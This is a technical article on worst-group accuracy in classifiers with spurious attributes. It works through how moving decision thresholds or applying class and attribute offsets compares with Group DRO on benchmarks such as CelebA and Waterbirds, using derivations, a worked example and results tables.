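# Worst-group accuracy gains from decision-threshold and class-prior adjustment alone

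## Worst-group accuracy, decision thresholds and the final layer

A classifier can be right about most inputs and still fail on a rare kind, often because it has learned a cue that matches the right answer in most, but not all, of the training data. Researchers measure this failure by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across a set of groups chosen in advance, and judge robust training methods by how much they raise it. Several studies have achieved much of the same gain with networks trained in the standard way, by moving the decision threshold or refitting the last layer.

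A standard example is classifying hair as blond or not blond in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Of the 162,770 training images, only 1,387 (0.9%) show blond men. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on CelebA in the ordinary way. It classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men. This failure has little effect on the average because blond men are so few. A classifier that got every blond man wrong and everyone else right would still score 99.1% on images in the training proportions.

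### Groups and their accuracies

Each CelebA image has a label that the classifier must predict (blond or not blond) and a spurious attribute (the person's gender). A spurious attribute is a property of the input that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define it. About 94% of the blond people in the CelebA training set are women, while the non-blond people are split almost evenly between women and men. A group consists of all examples that have the same label and attribute value, so CelebA has four groups.

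The accuracy within group $g$ is $A_g$, and that group's share of the test data is $p_g$. Average accuracy is $\sum_g p_g A_g$, unbiased accuracy is the unweighted mean of the $A_g$, and worst-group accuracy is $\min_g A_g$. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) reports all three for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CelebA: 95.5% average, 77.7% unbiased and 34.5% worst-group.

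Worst-group accuracy also varies the most between training runs. Its standard deviation over three runs was 6.1 points, against 0.4 for average accuracy. Small test groups are probably part of the reason. CelebA's test set has only 180 images of blond men, so one misclassified image lowers accuracy on that group by more than half a point.

### ERM and Group DRO

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

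$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Blond men supply 0.9% of the terms in that sum, so the network gives up little by getting them wrong. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average over examples with a maximum over groups, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

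The training objective is the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not at test time.

On CelebA, Group DRO did no better than ERM when Sagawa and colleagues trained the networks until they fit the training images almost perfectly. Both methods ended at 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group. A network with almost no loss on any training example has no bad group left to improve, and the failure shows up only on new images. Group DRO did much better than ERM when the experimenters kept the networks from fitting perfectly. With a strong penalty on large weights, Group DRO reached 86.7% on the worst group and ERM 37.8%; after a single pass through the data, the figures were 88.3% and 25.0%. Group DRO's average accuracy was two to three points lower than ERM's. Robust training can thus more than double the share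 of blond men that the network classifies correctly, but the cause of this rise is in dispute.

### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets called CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto scenes of land or water, so that 95% of the training birds of each kind appear on the matching background. In MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote many of the contradictions with negation words such as "never" and "nothing", which became the spurious attribute. CivilComments contains online comments labelled for toxicity, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity such as a religion or a race. The training-set shares below come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness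 of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | Label and class shares | Spurious attribute | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird 76.8%, waterbird 23.2% | land or water background | waterbirds on land, 1.2% |
| CelebA | non-blond 85.1%, blond 14.9% | gender | blond men, 0.9% |
| CivilComments | non-toxic 88.7%, toxic 11.3% | mention of an identity | toxic, no identity, 4.7% |
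| MultiNLI | three classes of about 33.3% each | negation word in the second sentence | entailment with negation, 0.7% |

Of the four datasets, only MultiNLI has balanced classes. In the other three, the smallest group belongs to the rarer class, so anything that makes a classifier more likely to predict that class also tends to help the smallest group, however the classifier uses the attribute. MultiNLI is a useful check because it has no class imbalance to correct.

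The Waterbirds validation and test sets also differ from the training set. They show each kind of bird on land and on water in equal numbers, whereas 95% of the training images of each kind show the bird on its matching background. The class shares are nearly the same as in training (266 of the 1,199 validation images, or 22%, show waterbirds). Anyone who tunes a threshold or refits a layer on Waterbirds validation data is therefore using data in which the background no longer predicts the label. This is not true of CelebA, where blond men make up 0.9% of the validation set, as they do of the training set.

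CivilComments exists in two versions. The one in the table merges all identities into a single yes-or-no attribute. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection most researchers get the data from, treats eight identities separately and splits each by toxicity, which gives 16 overlapping groups. Worst-group accuracy on one version is therefore a poor guide to worst-group accuracy on the other. On the WILDS version, an ERM model scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

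Class frequency and spurious attribute can pull in the same direction, and a factorisation by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, shows how. They split an input $x$ into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label, and an attribute $a$. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

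The middle factor carries any spurious correlation, and the last is the class prior, or the frequency of the class. Both make a network less likely to label a blond man in CelebA as blond, while only the class prior does so for a blond woman. Blond hair appears in 14.9% of the training images overall, 2.0% of those of men and 24.2% of those of women. When a network misses most blond men, the error rate alone does not show how much of the error comes from each factor. Of these four datasets, Yang and colleagues class only Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of spurious correlation. They class MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, and their version of CivilComments as a case of both attribute and class imbalance.

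### What an adjustment can change

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The backbone, meaning all layers before the last, turns the input into a feature vector $z$. The final layer turns $z$ into one score per class, called a logit:

$$s_c(x) = w_c \cdot z + b_c$$

The prediction is the class with the highest logit. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the final layer as setting how much each feature counts towards each class. All the adjustments discussed here leave the backbone unchanged, but they differ in how much they can change the rest of the model.

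A class offset adds a constant $t_c$ to the logit of class $c$ for every input. With two classes, only the difference between the constants matters, so a class offset is equivalent to moving the decision threshold, and there is one number to choose. Seo and Han instead multiply each class's score by a separate factor. This is equivalent to a class offset when the scores are probabilities, because multiplying a probability by a factor adds a constant to its logarithm. They choose the factors on a validation set with group labels.

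An attribute offset lets the constant depend on the spurious attribute, so that men and women in CelebA have different thresholds. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) propose a rule of this form in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*. With two classes and two attribute values, there are two numbers to choose, and the attribute of every test input must be known or estimated. Seo and Han's variant approximates this rule without using the attribute, by sorting feature vectors into 20 clusters and fitting separate scaling factors in each. The quality of the approximation depends on whether the clusters happen to separate men from women.

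Last-layer retraining is the most flexible adjustment. It freezes the backbone and fits new weights $w_c$ and constants $b_c$ on held-out data. A ResNet-50 feature vector has 2,048 entries, so a two-class problem requires fitting 2,049 numbers instead of one or two. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is last-layer retraining on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group.

Suppose we rank all CelebA images by how far the "blond" logit exceeds the "non-blond" logit. A class offset moves the decision threshold without changing this ranking. An attribute offset can move the men up or down relative to the women, but it cannot change the order within either group. A new final layer can change the whole ranking, within the limits of the frozen features. So if a class offset reproduces a gain in worst-group accuracy, the gain did not require a better ranking or better features.

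### Encoded and used

"Reliance on gender" can mean that a network encodes gender or that it uses gender. A network encodes an attribute if someone can predict the attribute from its feature vectors, typically by training a simple classifier on them. It uses the attribute if changing only the attribute changes its predictions. A network can encode an attribute without using it, because the final layer may give the relevant features no weight.

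Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network can encode a useful feature and make almost no use of it. They trained networks on images with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. The bottom picture was the core feature, but the digit also agreed with the label in every training example. The trained networks relied on the digit alone and scored 0% on the worst group, where the two halves disagree. For two of the three kinds of bottom picture, a new linear classifier on the same features still recovered the core feature with high accuracy.

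Class offsets, attribute offsets and last-layer retraining keep the feature vectors fixed, so they cannot alter what a network encodes. They can reduce its reliance on a spurious attribute only by changing how it uses the encoded information. Robust training from scratch, however, may also change the backbone.

The most direct measure of use is the flip rate, the share of predictions that change when only the spurious attribute changes. If $x_i'$ is the input $x_i$ with its attribute altered, and $h$ gives the predicted class,

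$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h(x_i')]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Waterbirds suits the measure well, because one can paste the same bird onto the other background. CelebA would need an edit that changes a person's apparent gender and leaves the hair alone, which is much harder to guarantee. In MultiNLI, taking out a "never" will often change the correct label, and then a changed prediction is no fault.

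The flip rate depends on the threshold. In a two-class problem, a prediction flips when the threshold lies between the scores of $x_i$ and $x_i'$. A class offset does not change the distance between those scores, but it can move the threshold into or out of the interval between them. The flip rate may therefore fall even though the attribute affects the scores about as much as before.

### The usual reading of a rise

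Researchers commonly take a rise in worst-group accuracy to mean that the model relies less on the attribute. Sagawa and colleagues predicted that a model that learns the correlation between attribute and label should do badly on the groups where the correlation fails. Later work uses accuracy on those groups to infer whether the model learned the correlation. According to *WILDS*, a worst-group accuracy that is high relative to the average "implies that the model is not spuriously associating a demographic identity with toxicity". *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) draws the same conclusion about its own training method from a strong worst-group score on CivilComments. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) goes further and uses the gap between average and worst-group accuracy as its measure of reliance, and *Out of Spuriousity* (2024)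 treats a large gap as a strong indicator of reliance.

A large accuracy gap between groups that differ only in background does show that the classifier uses the background. If waterbirds over land and over water are otherwise alike, and the classifier is right on 95% of them over water and 60% over land, then at least 35% must get a different answer when the background changes. We can conclude much less from a small gap. If the classifier is right on 86% of waterbirds over either background, changing the background could flip its answer for none of them, or for as many as 28% if the birds it misses over land are all different from those it misses over water.

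The class prior and the difficulty of a group's examples can also lower worst-group accuracy, apart from any effect of the spurious attribute. *WILDS* warns that some groups may have noisier labels or harder examples than others. Method rankings also differ between benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group results that Yang and colleagues had published and found only a mild correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts. If worst-group accuracy measured one general ability to ignore spurious attributes, the rankings should be more alike, but the datasets differ in so many ways that the disagreement is hard to attribute to the metric alone.

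When worst-group accuracy on CelebA rises from about 41% to 87%, the network may encode gender less than before, or it may encode gender just as well but use it less. It may also do neither, and only predict "blond" more often for both women and men. The accuracy gain alone doesn't show which kind of reliance on gender has fallen, if either.

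## How moving a threshold raises worst-group accuracy

A class offset makes a network predict "blond" more readily for everyone, so a network that misses most blond men will classify more of them correctly. Bayes' rule shows how large the offset should be and what the offset cannot do about the attribute.

### Correcting for class frequency

For a label $y$ that is 1 or 0, Bayes' rule in terms of log-odds is

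$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid y=1)}{p(x\mid y=0)} + \log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence, or how much more typical the input is of class 1 than of class 0. The last term is the log prior odds, which are the same for every input. Suppose a classifier comes from data in which class 1 has frequency $\pi$, and someone applies it where the frequency is $\pi'$. If each class still looks the same as before, the evidence does not change, and the correct log-odds are the old ones plus a constant:

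$$\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A change of class frequencies therefore calls for a class offset and no retraining.

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) give the correction for any number of classes and describe the formula as already well known. They multiply each class's predicted probability by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to sum to one. Their example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so a model trained on it overstates the risk in a population where the disease is rare.

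If the new class frequencies are unknown, they can be estimated from unlabelled data by expectation-maximisation (EM). EM corrects the predictions using the current estimate of the frequencies, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate, and repeats. The method was tested on artificial data with a small network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6% with the estimated frequencies and to 94.0% with the true ones. When the classes were also equally common in the test data, no correction was needed and accuracy stayed at about 87%.

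Saerens and colleagues wanted the highest accuracy on the new data. To do equally well by rare and common classes, one can instead correct towards equal frequencies, whatever the real ones are. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, show that this minimises the balanced error, the plain mean of the error rates of the classes. The best prediction is then the class under which the input is most likely:

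$$\arg\max_c\, p(x\mid y=c) = \arg\max_c\,\big[s_c(x) - \log \pi_c\big]$$

Here $s_c$ is the logit and $\pi_c$ the training frequency of class $c$. Subtracting the log frequency from the logit is called logit adjustment. Like Seo and Han's scaling, it is a form of class offset. Dividing each class's probability by its frequency gives the same predictions, and with two classes, so does moving the threshold. If $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1 and $\pi$ is that class's training frequency, the adjusted rule chooses class 1 when $p/\pi > (1-p)/(1-\pi)$, which simplifies to $p > \pi$. If 15% of training examples are positive, the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.15.

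Multiplying the logits has a limit that subtracting from them does not. As Menon and colleagues point out, dividing each logit by its class frequency can never move a rare class with a negative logit above a class with a positive one.

### When the class counts give the wrong offset

The derivation assumes that the network's outputs are the true probabilities, and they often are not. If a network is calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the inputs it gives an 80% probability of belonging to a class do belong to it. According to *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), logit adjustment cannot give unbiased predictions without calibration. Menon and colleagues allow for miscalibration by subtracting $\tau \log \pi_c$, where $\tau$ is tunable.

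According to *Prior2Posterior* (2024), the correct adjustment divides a model's predicted probability for each class by the average probability the model assigns to that class across inputs, which may differ from the class's frequency in the training data. This adjustment raised the accuracy of published models by 0.2 to 1.7 points on two image collections with many rare classes.

In a two-class problem, these refinements matter only to someone who computes the offset from a formula. Each produces a single number, and a search over thresholds on validation data will find a good value for it even if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

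### A worked example

The effect on worst-group accuracy is easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve exactly. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for 15% of examples and $-1$ for the rest. A spurious attribute $a$, also $+1$ or $-1$, agrees with the label 90% of the time in both classes. A core feature $u$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $+1.5$ for positives and $-1.5$ for negatives. Given the label, $u$ and $a$ are independent. The log-odds of a positive are then

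$$3u + 2.20\,a - 1.73$$

The 3 comes from the ratio of the two normal densities, 2.20 is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, and $-1.73$ is $\log(0.15/0.85)$. The rule with the highest average accuracy predicts positive when this sum is above zero, so $u$ must exceed $-0.15$ when $a = +1$ and $1.31$ when $a = -1$.

Positives with $a = -1$ make up 1.5% of the data. Their core feature is centred on 1.5, barely above the threshold that applies to them, and the rule classifies 57.5% of them correctly. All figures in the table are percentages, and the average weights groups by their natural shares.

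| What the rule removes | Positive, $a=+1$ | Positive, $a=-1$ | Negative, $a=+1$ | Negative, $a=-1$ | Average | Flip rate, natural classes | Flip rate, balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Bayes-optimal) | 95.1 | 57.5 | 91.1 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 13.0 | 23.1 |
| Class prior | 98.7 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Attribute term | 82.2 | 82.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 95.7 | 0 | 0 |
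| Both | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the class prior means dropping the class offset of $-1.73$. This raises worst-group accuracy by 20 points, even though the attribute keeps its weight of 2.20. Removing the attribute term as well brings worst-group accuracy to 93.3%, so dropping the offset alone gives 57% of the total gain.

Removing the attribute term alone, and keeping the class prior, raises worst-group accuracy to 82.2%, or 69% of the same rise, so the attribute accounts for more than the 43% left over from the class prior's share. The two shares add up to more than 100% because both terms move the same group across the same steep part of the normal curve, and removing either one recovers much of the lost accuracy. Even if a class offset reproduces most of a robust method's gain on a real dataset, the attribute may still be responsible for a large part of the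 original failure.

The class offset can raise or lower the overall flip rate depending on the test set's class balance, so two researchers using different test sets could disagree about whether it increased the classifier's reliance on the attribute. The two thresholds on $u$ stay 1.46 apart with or without the class prior, but the interval between them moves. Under the Bayes-optimal rule, the interval lies mostly among the positives, so changing the attribute flips 37.6% of positives and 8.7% of negatives. The class offset centres the interval between the classes, and 20.9% of each then flip. Because negatives are 85% of the natural data, the overall flip rate there rises from 13.0% to 20.9%. On a test set with balanced classes, it falls from 23.1% to 20.9%.

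No other class offset raises worst-group accuracy above 77.9%. Every class offset gives a rule of the form $3u + 2.20\,a > k$. At $k = 0$, accuracy is 77.9% on both positives with $a = -1$ and negatives with $a = +1$. Raising $k$ reduces accuracy on those positives, and lowering it reduces accuracy on those negatives, so any other value puts one group below 77.9%.

By the same argument, the ceiling for an attribute weight of $w$ instead of 2.20 is $\Phi(1.5 - w/3)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The ceiling is 93.3% when the weight is zero and 51.4% when it is twice 2.20. Worst-group accuracy therefore reflects the attribute's weight better after the best class offset than before it, although a weaker core feature would also lower the ceiling.

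### Priors that depend on the attribute

The class correction assumes that each class looks the same in the new data as in training. This fails when the link between attribute and label changes. If half of the blond people in a new set of photographs are men, blond people as a class no longer look as they did in CelebA. The assumption can still hold within each group, since blond men may look like the blond men in the training set however many of them there are. Holding the attribute fixed in Bayes' rule gives

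$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x,a)}{P(y=0\mid x,a)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid y=1,a)}{p(x\mid y=0,a)} + \log\frac{P(y=1\mid a)}{P(y=0\mid a)}$$

In the worked example, positives are 61% of the examples with $a = +1$ and 1.9% of those with $a = -1$, so the last term is 0.46 for $a = +1$ and $-3.93$ for $a = -1$. Subtracting this term applies an attribute offset and leaves only $3u$. Every group then reaches 93.3% accuracy, and no prediction flips.

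The price is a drop in average accuracy from 97.8% to 93.3% on data with the training frequencies, where the attribute is useful information. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, therefore argue against always discarding it. A doctor who reads an ambiguous test takes into account how common the disease is among patients of that kind, and a classifier could do the same if someone keeps its frequencies up to date. They treat label and attribute as one enlarged label and train a network to predict the pair. Writing $P_s$ for probabilities in the training data and $P_t$ for those in the target data, they compute

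$$P_t(y,a\mid x) \propto \frac{P_s(y,a\mid x)}{P_s(y,a)}\,P_t(y,a)$$

and sum over the attribute to get a prediction for the label. The target frequencies can be equal, for robustness, or the actual ones, which they estimate with the EM procedure of Saerens and colleagues. They tested the second option on coloured digits and on chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was the patient's sex. The adapted classifier ranked examples better than classifiers built to ignore the attribute. On the digits, the two drew level only when attribute and label were uncorrelated, so that the attribute had nothing to add.

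Sun and colleagues built equal target frequencies into training and reached 84.7% accuracy on blond men in CelebA, compared with 87.4% for Group DRO and 80.8% for ERM. Their ERM figure is far above the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, in large part because Sun and colleagues selected settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they selected by average accuracy, ERM scored 40.3% on the same group. On MultiNLI, their method scored 76.3% and ERM 68.6%. Because MultiNLI has balanced classes, there is no class prior to remove, and a class offset cannot explain this gain. The gain must come from the attribute's share of the prior or from the different training.

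They also reversed the correction by estimating CelebA's real test frequencies and putting them back. Accuracy on blond men fell from 84.7% to 51.3%, while accuracy on non-blond people of either gender rose above 97%. A change of offsets should have roughly this effect. However, the comparison may not be between identical networks, because all four groups improved on Waterbirds at this step, and new offsets on one fixed network would be very unlikely to do that.

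*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses the case where only the label frequencies within each attribute value change. In that case, a fixed classifier keeps its accuracy in every group, so worst-group accuracy, unlike average accuracy, does not depend on the mix of groups in the test set. For each attribute value, moving the threshold trades errors on one class for errors on the other along a fixed curve. An attribute offset on CelebA can therefore label more blond men correctly by mislabelling more non-blond men, but it cannot reduce both kinds of error.

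### Putting the offset inside the training loss

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, apply the attribute's prior during training. They start from the rule that maximises unbiased accuracy, which is to choose the class with the largest value of $\sum_a P(y,a\mid x)/P(y,a)$. If the input leaves no doubt about its attribute value $a_x$, the sum has a single term and the rule subtracts $\log P(y,a_x)$ from each logit. This is the attribute offset again, because $P(a_x)$ is the same for every class. Their training loss adds the term instead:

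$$\ell(x,y) = -\log\frac{\exp\big(s_y(x)+\log \hat P(y,a_x)\big)}{\sum_{c}\exp\big(s_c(x)+\log \hat P(c,a_x)\big)}$$

The hats mark estimates. Training fits the sum of the logit and the log prior to the data, including its frequencies. Because the sum already includes the prior, the logit doesn't have to account for it. At test time the network predicts from the logits alone, so it doesn't need the attribute of the input. In the worked example, the positive logit for a positive with $a=-1$ must exceed the negative logit by an additional 3.93 to reach the same loss as without the correction.

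Menon and colleagues had done the same with class frequencies. They expect adjusting the loss and adjusting after training to give the same result when the training objective is convex, meaning it has no separate local minima. A neural network may reach a different solution because the whole network trains under the changed loss.

In one setting, though, adjusting the loss does not help. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) studies linear classifiers with far more parameters than training examples. After long enough training, the adjusted loss leads to the same separating boundary as ordinary training, but subtracting constants afterwards restores accuracy on the rare class. Group DRO likewise lost its advantage on CelebA once the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly.

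Liu and colleagues train without attribute labels. They train a second network with a loss that favours examples it already fits well, so that it relies on the spurious cue, and use its predicted class as a guess at the attribute. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA. They quote 62.9% and 46.9% for ERM, and 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO, which uses group labels.

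Part of the gain comes from a further step that blends images from small groups with images of the same class from large groups. On a set of face photographs with age as the label and gender as the attribute, the logit correction alone raised accuracy on the minority group from 56.9% to 66.5%, and adding the blending raised it to 69.7%. Because the backbone could change throughout training, these results do not show how much the same offset would raise worst-group accuracy with fixed features.

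### Does an attribute offset remove the attribute or use it?

In the worked example, setting one threshold for men and another for women cancels the score's gender term, even though it looks like more use of gender. The score contains $+2.20\,a$ and the offset contains $-2.20\,a$, so their sum does not depend on the attribute.

Whether a flip test confirms this depends on where the offset gets its value of $a$. If a program estimates the attribute from the same image that the network classifies, editing the image changes both terms and they still cancel. If the value comes from a stored record and the tester edits only the image, the network's score changes by 4.39 while the offset stays the same. In the worked example, 38.4% of predictions would then flip, about three times as many as with no correction. The offset removes the attribute's influence from the combined score, but the network's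 own scores depend on the attribute as much as before.

Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that some notions of equal treatment forbid basing decisions on an attribute such as sex, even when the purpose is to make errors more equal.

Exact cancellation requires each score to be the sum of one part that depends on the core feature and another that depends on the attribute. Scores have this form if the attribute does not affect the part of the input that contains the evidence for the label, a condition that Sun and colleagues discuss as "pure spuriousness". Under this condition, the best classifier for balanced data has the same error rate for both attribute values within each label. Sun and colleagues consider the condition more plausible for rich inputs, such as images and long texts, than for simple ones.

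Their example of failure is a single-bit input that is 1 if the label or the attribute is 1. An input of 0 means both are 0. An input of 1 can come from any of the other three groups, two of which have label 1, so when the groups are equally frequent the best guess is label 1. That guess is wrong for every example with label 0 and attribute 1, so accuracy on this group is 0% even though the groups are balanced. Knowing the attribute would not help much, because when it is 1 the input is 1 whatever the label is.

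Cancellation can also fail because the network gives the attribute more weight than the frequencies justify. Suppose a network in the worked example weights it at 4.39, twice the correct value. An offset computed from group counts removes 2.20 and leaves 2.20, so worst-group accuracy reaches only 77.9%. A search on validation data with group labels could find the larger offset needed.

Wrong guesses about the attribute reduce accuracy in a different way, by making the offset add to the attribute's effect instead of cancelling it. A positive with $a=-1$ has a 93.3% chance of a correct prediction if its attribute is guessed correctly, but only 51.4% if not. If 10% of the guesses for this group are wrong, its accuracy is 89.1%. If more than 37% are wrong, a plain class offset would give the group higher accuracy.

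The errors may well fall mostly in the smallest groups. When the guess is a biased network's predicted class, as it is in Liu and colleagues' training method, it is wrong for exactly the minority examples that the network classifies correctly.

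## The view that robust training mainly shifts predictions

If Group DRO improves accuracy on blond men mainly by making a network more likely to predict "blond", an ordinary network with a better threshold should do almost as well. Seo and Han tested this on several benchmarks, and on two of them an ERM network with a tuned class offset came within six points of Group DRO's worst-group accuracy. In a 2023 version of their paper, *Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, they wrote that the gains of robust methods "mainly come from trade-offs at the expense of average accuracy". The version published in 2025 weakens "mainly" to "often".

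### Class-specific scaling

The method starts from a network that someone has already trained, by ERM or by any robust method. For an input $x$, the network gives each class $c$ a score $p_c(x)$. Seo and Han multiply each score by a positive factor $f_c$ and predict the class with the largest product:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c\, f_c\, p_c(x)$$

With two classes, only the ratio of the factors matters, so one factor can stay at 1 while the other varies over a grid. On CelebA, a factor of 5.7 on the "blond" probability would move the threshold from 50% to 14.9%, the frequency of blond hair in the training data. For each value, Seo and Han measure every group's accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They keep the value with the highest worst-group accuracy and apply it to the test set. The same search can instead maximize unbiased or average accuracy.

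A full grid search is impossible with many classes. FMoW, a satellite image dataset, has 62 classes of building and land use, so trying ten values per factor would give $10^{61}$ combinations even with one factor fixed. Seo and Han therefore search greedily, tuning one class's factor at a time while the others stay fixed. This is fast but may miss the best combination.

The scores being scaled are almost certainly probabilities, not logits, so scaling them amounts to adding an offset to each class's logit. The usual training loss pushes the two logits of a two-class network by equal amounts in opposite directions, so after training one is close to the negative of the other. Multiplying by a positive factor cannot raise a negative logit above a positive one, so scaling logits would change almost no predictions, and the gains on CelebA are far too large for that. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues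 (2023) write out the same equivalence for their own method in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*.

Wei and colleagues also prove that scaling a classifier's predicted probabilities is enough to achieve one kind of robustness. Suppose an adversary chooses how much each class counts, within a fixed distance $\delta$ of equal weights, and the classifier must keep its loss low under the worst choice. The best classifier multiplies the true probability of each class by $g_c/\pi_c$, where $g_c$ is the adversary's weight and $\pi_c$ is the class's training frequency. If the network's probabilities are accurate, no retraining is necessary. The bound on the method's loss grows with the average distance between the network's probabilities and the true ones. Wei and colleagues find the weights with an iterative procedure that gives more weight to classes with a high validation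 loss, instead of searching a grid.

However, the theorem is about classes, and two of CelebA's four groups, blond men and blond women, share the label "blond". One factor per class cannot give the men more weight than the women. Wei and colleagues therefore also describe a version with a separate set of factors for each attribute value, which requires knowing the attribute of every test input.

### How much of the gain a class offset reproduces

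The worst-group accuracies below, in percent, come from Seo and Han. The last column shows the gain from scaling the ERM network divided by the gain from Group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with scaling | Group DRO | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 88.4 | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 45% |
| CivilComments | 54.5 | 65.5 | 67.7 | 83% |

On CelebA, adjusting one number after training reproduces nine-tenths of the gain in worst-group accuracy from robust training. The remaining 5.6 points correspond to about ten of the 180 blond men in the test set. On FMoW, Group DRO did not improve on ERM, so there was no gain to reproduce.

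The share is smallest on Waterbirds, where the classes are closest to balanced. The log prior odds of the rarer class are $-1.20$ there, $-1.74$ on CelebA and $-2.06$ on CivilComments, so a class offset has less to correct on Waterbirds. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and the order of CelebA and CivilComments doesn't fit this one. MultiNLI would be a better test because its classes are balanced.

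The size of the gain also depends on how the experimenters chose the ERM network. Sun and colleagues selected one by worst-group accuracy, and without any offset it came within two points of scaled ERM. This leaves Group DRO little to gain on CelebA. A robust method can therefore get credit for an improvement that came from using group labels to choose among training runs.

### The price in average accuracy

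In their main results, Seo and Han report that scaled ERM reaches 82.8% worst-group accuracy and 95.8% average accuracy on CelebA. These figures come from different classifiers because the search picks a separate scaling factor for each measure. The factor that gives the best worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy to 92.2%, from 95.5% before scaling.

A drop of 3.3 points on 19,962 test images means about 660 additional errors. With the same change, the network correctly classifies about 87 more blond men. For total errors to still rise by 660, it must newly label at least 746 non-blond people as blond, more than eight for each additional blond man it classifies correctly. The true number is higher because scaling also corrects errors on some blond women.

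Group DRO showed a similar tradeoff in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. Both procedures increase accuracy on a rare group but make more errors on common ones, as would be expected if robust training mainly shifts predictions.

The trade-off between minority-group and majority-group accuracy varies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied Group DRO to networks that had already undergone ordinary training, mostly with only 800 training examples. In one case, accuracy rose on minority groups, but both confidence and accuracy fell on majority groups. In another, the network classified many more minority examples correctly while accuracy on the majority groups stayed high. A class offset could produce the second result only if few majority examples had scores near the old threshold.

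### Robust coverage

Since scaling can trade average accuracy for worst-group accuracy, a comparison at one threshold is partly a comparison of thresholds. Seo and Han therefore summarise the whole trade-off in a measure they call robust coverage. Let $A(f)$ be the average accuracy with factors $f$, and let $R(f)$ be the robust accuracy, either worst-group or unbiased. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \int_0^1 \max_f \big\{ R(f) : A(f) \ge c \big\}\, dc$$

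For each level $c$, the formula takes the highest robust accuracy that any scaling achieves while average accuracy is at least $c$. Coverage is the mean of these values over all levels from 0 to 1. The value is zero at levels that no scaling can reach.

A class offset cannot change coverage, because coverage already takes the maximum over all class offsets. In the previous section's worked example, the rules with and without the class prior use the same scores with different thresholds, so both have a coverage of 76.0% (with worst-group accuracy as $R$). Removing the attribute term changes the scores and raises coverage to 89.3%.

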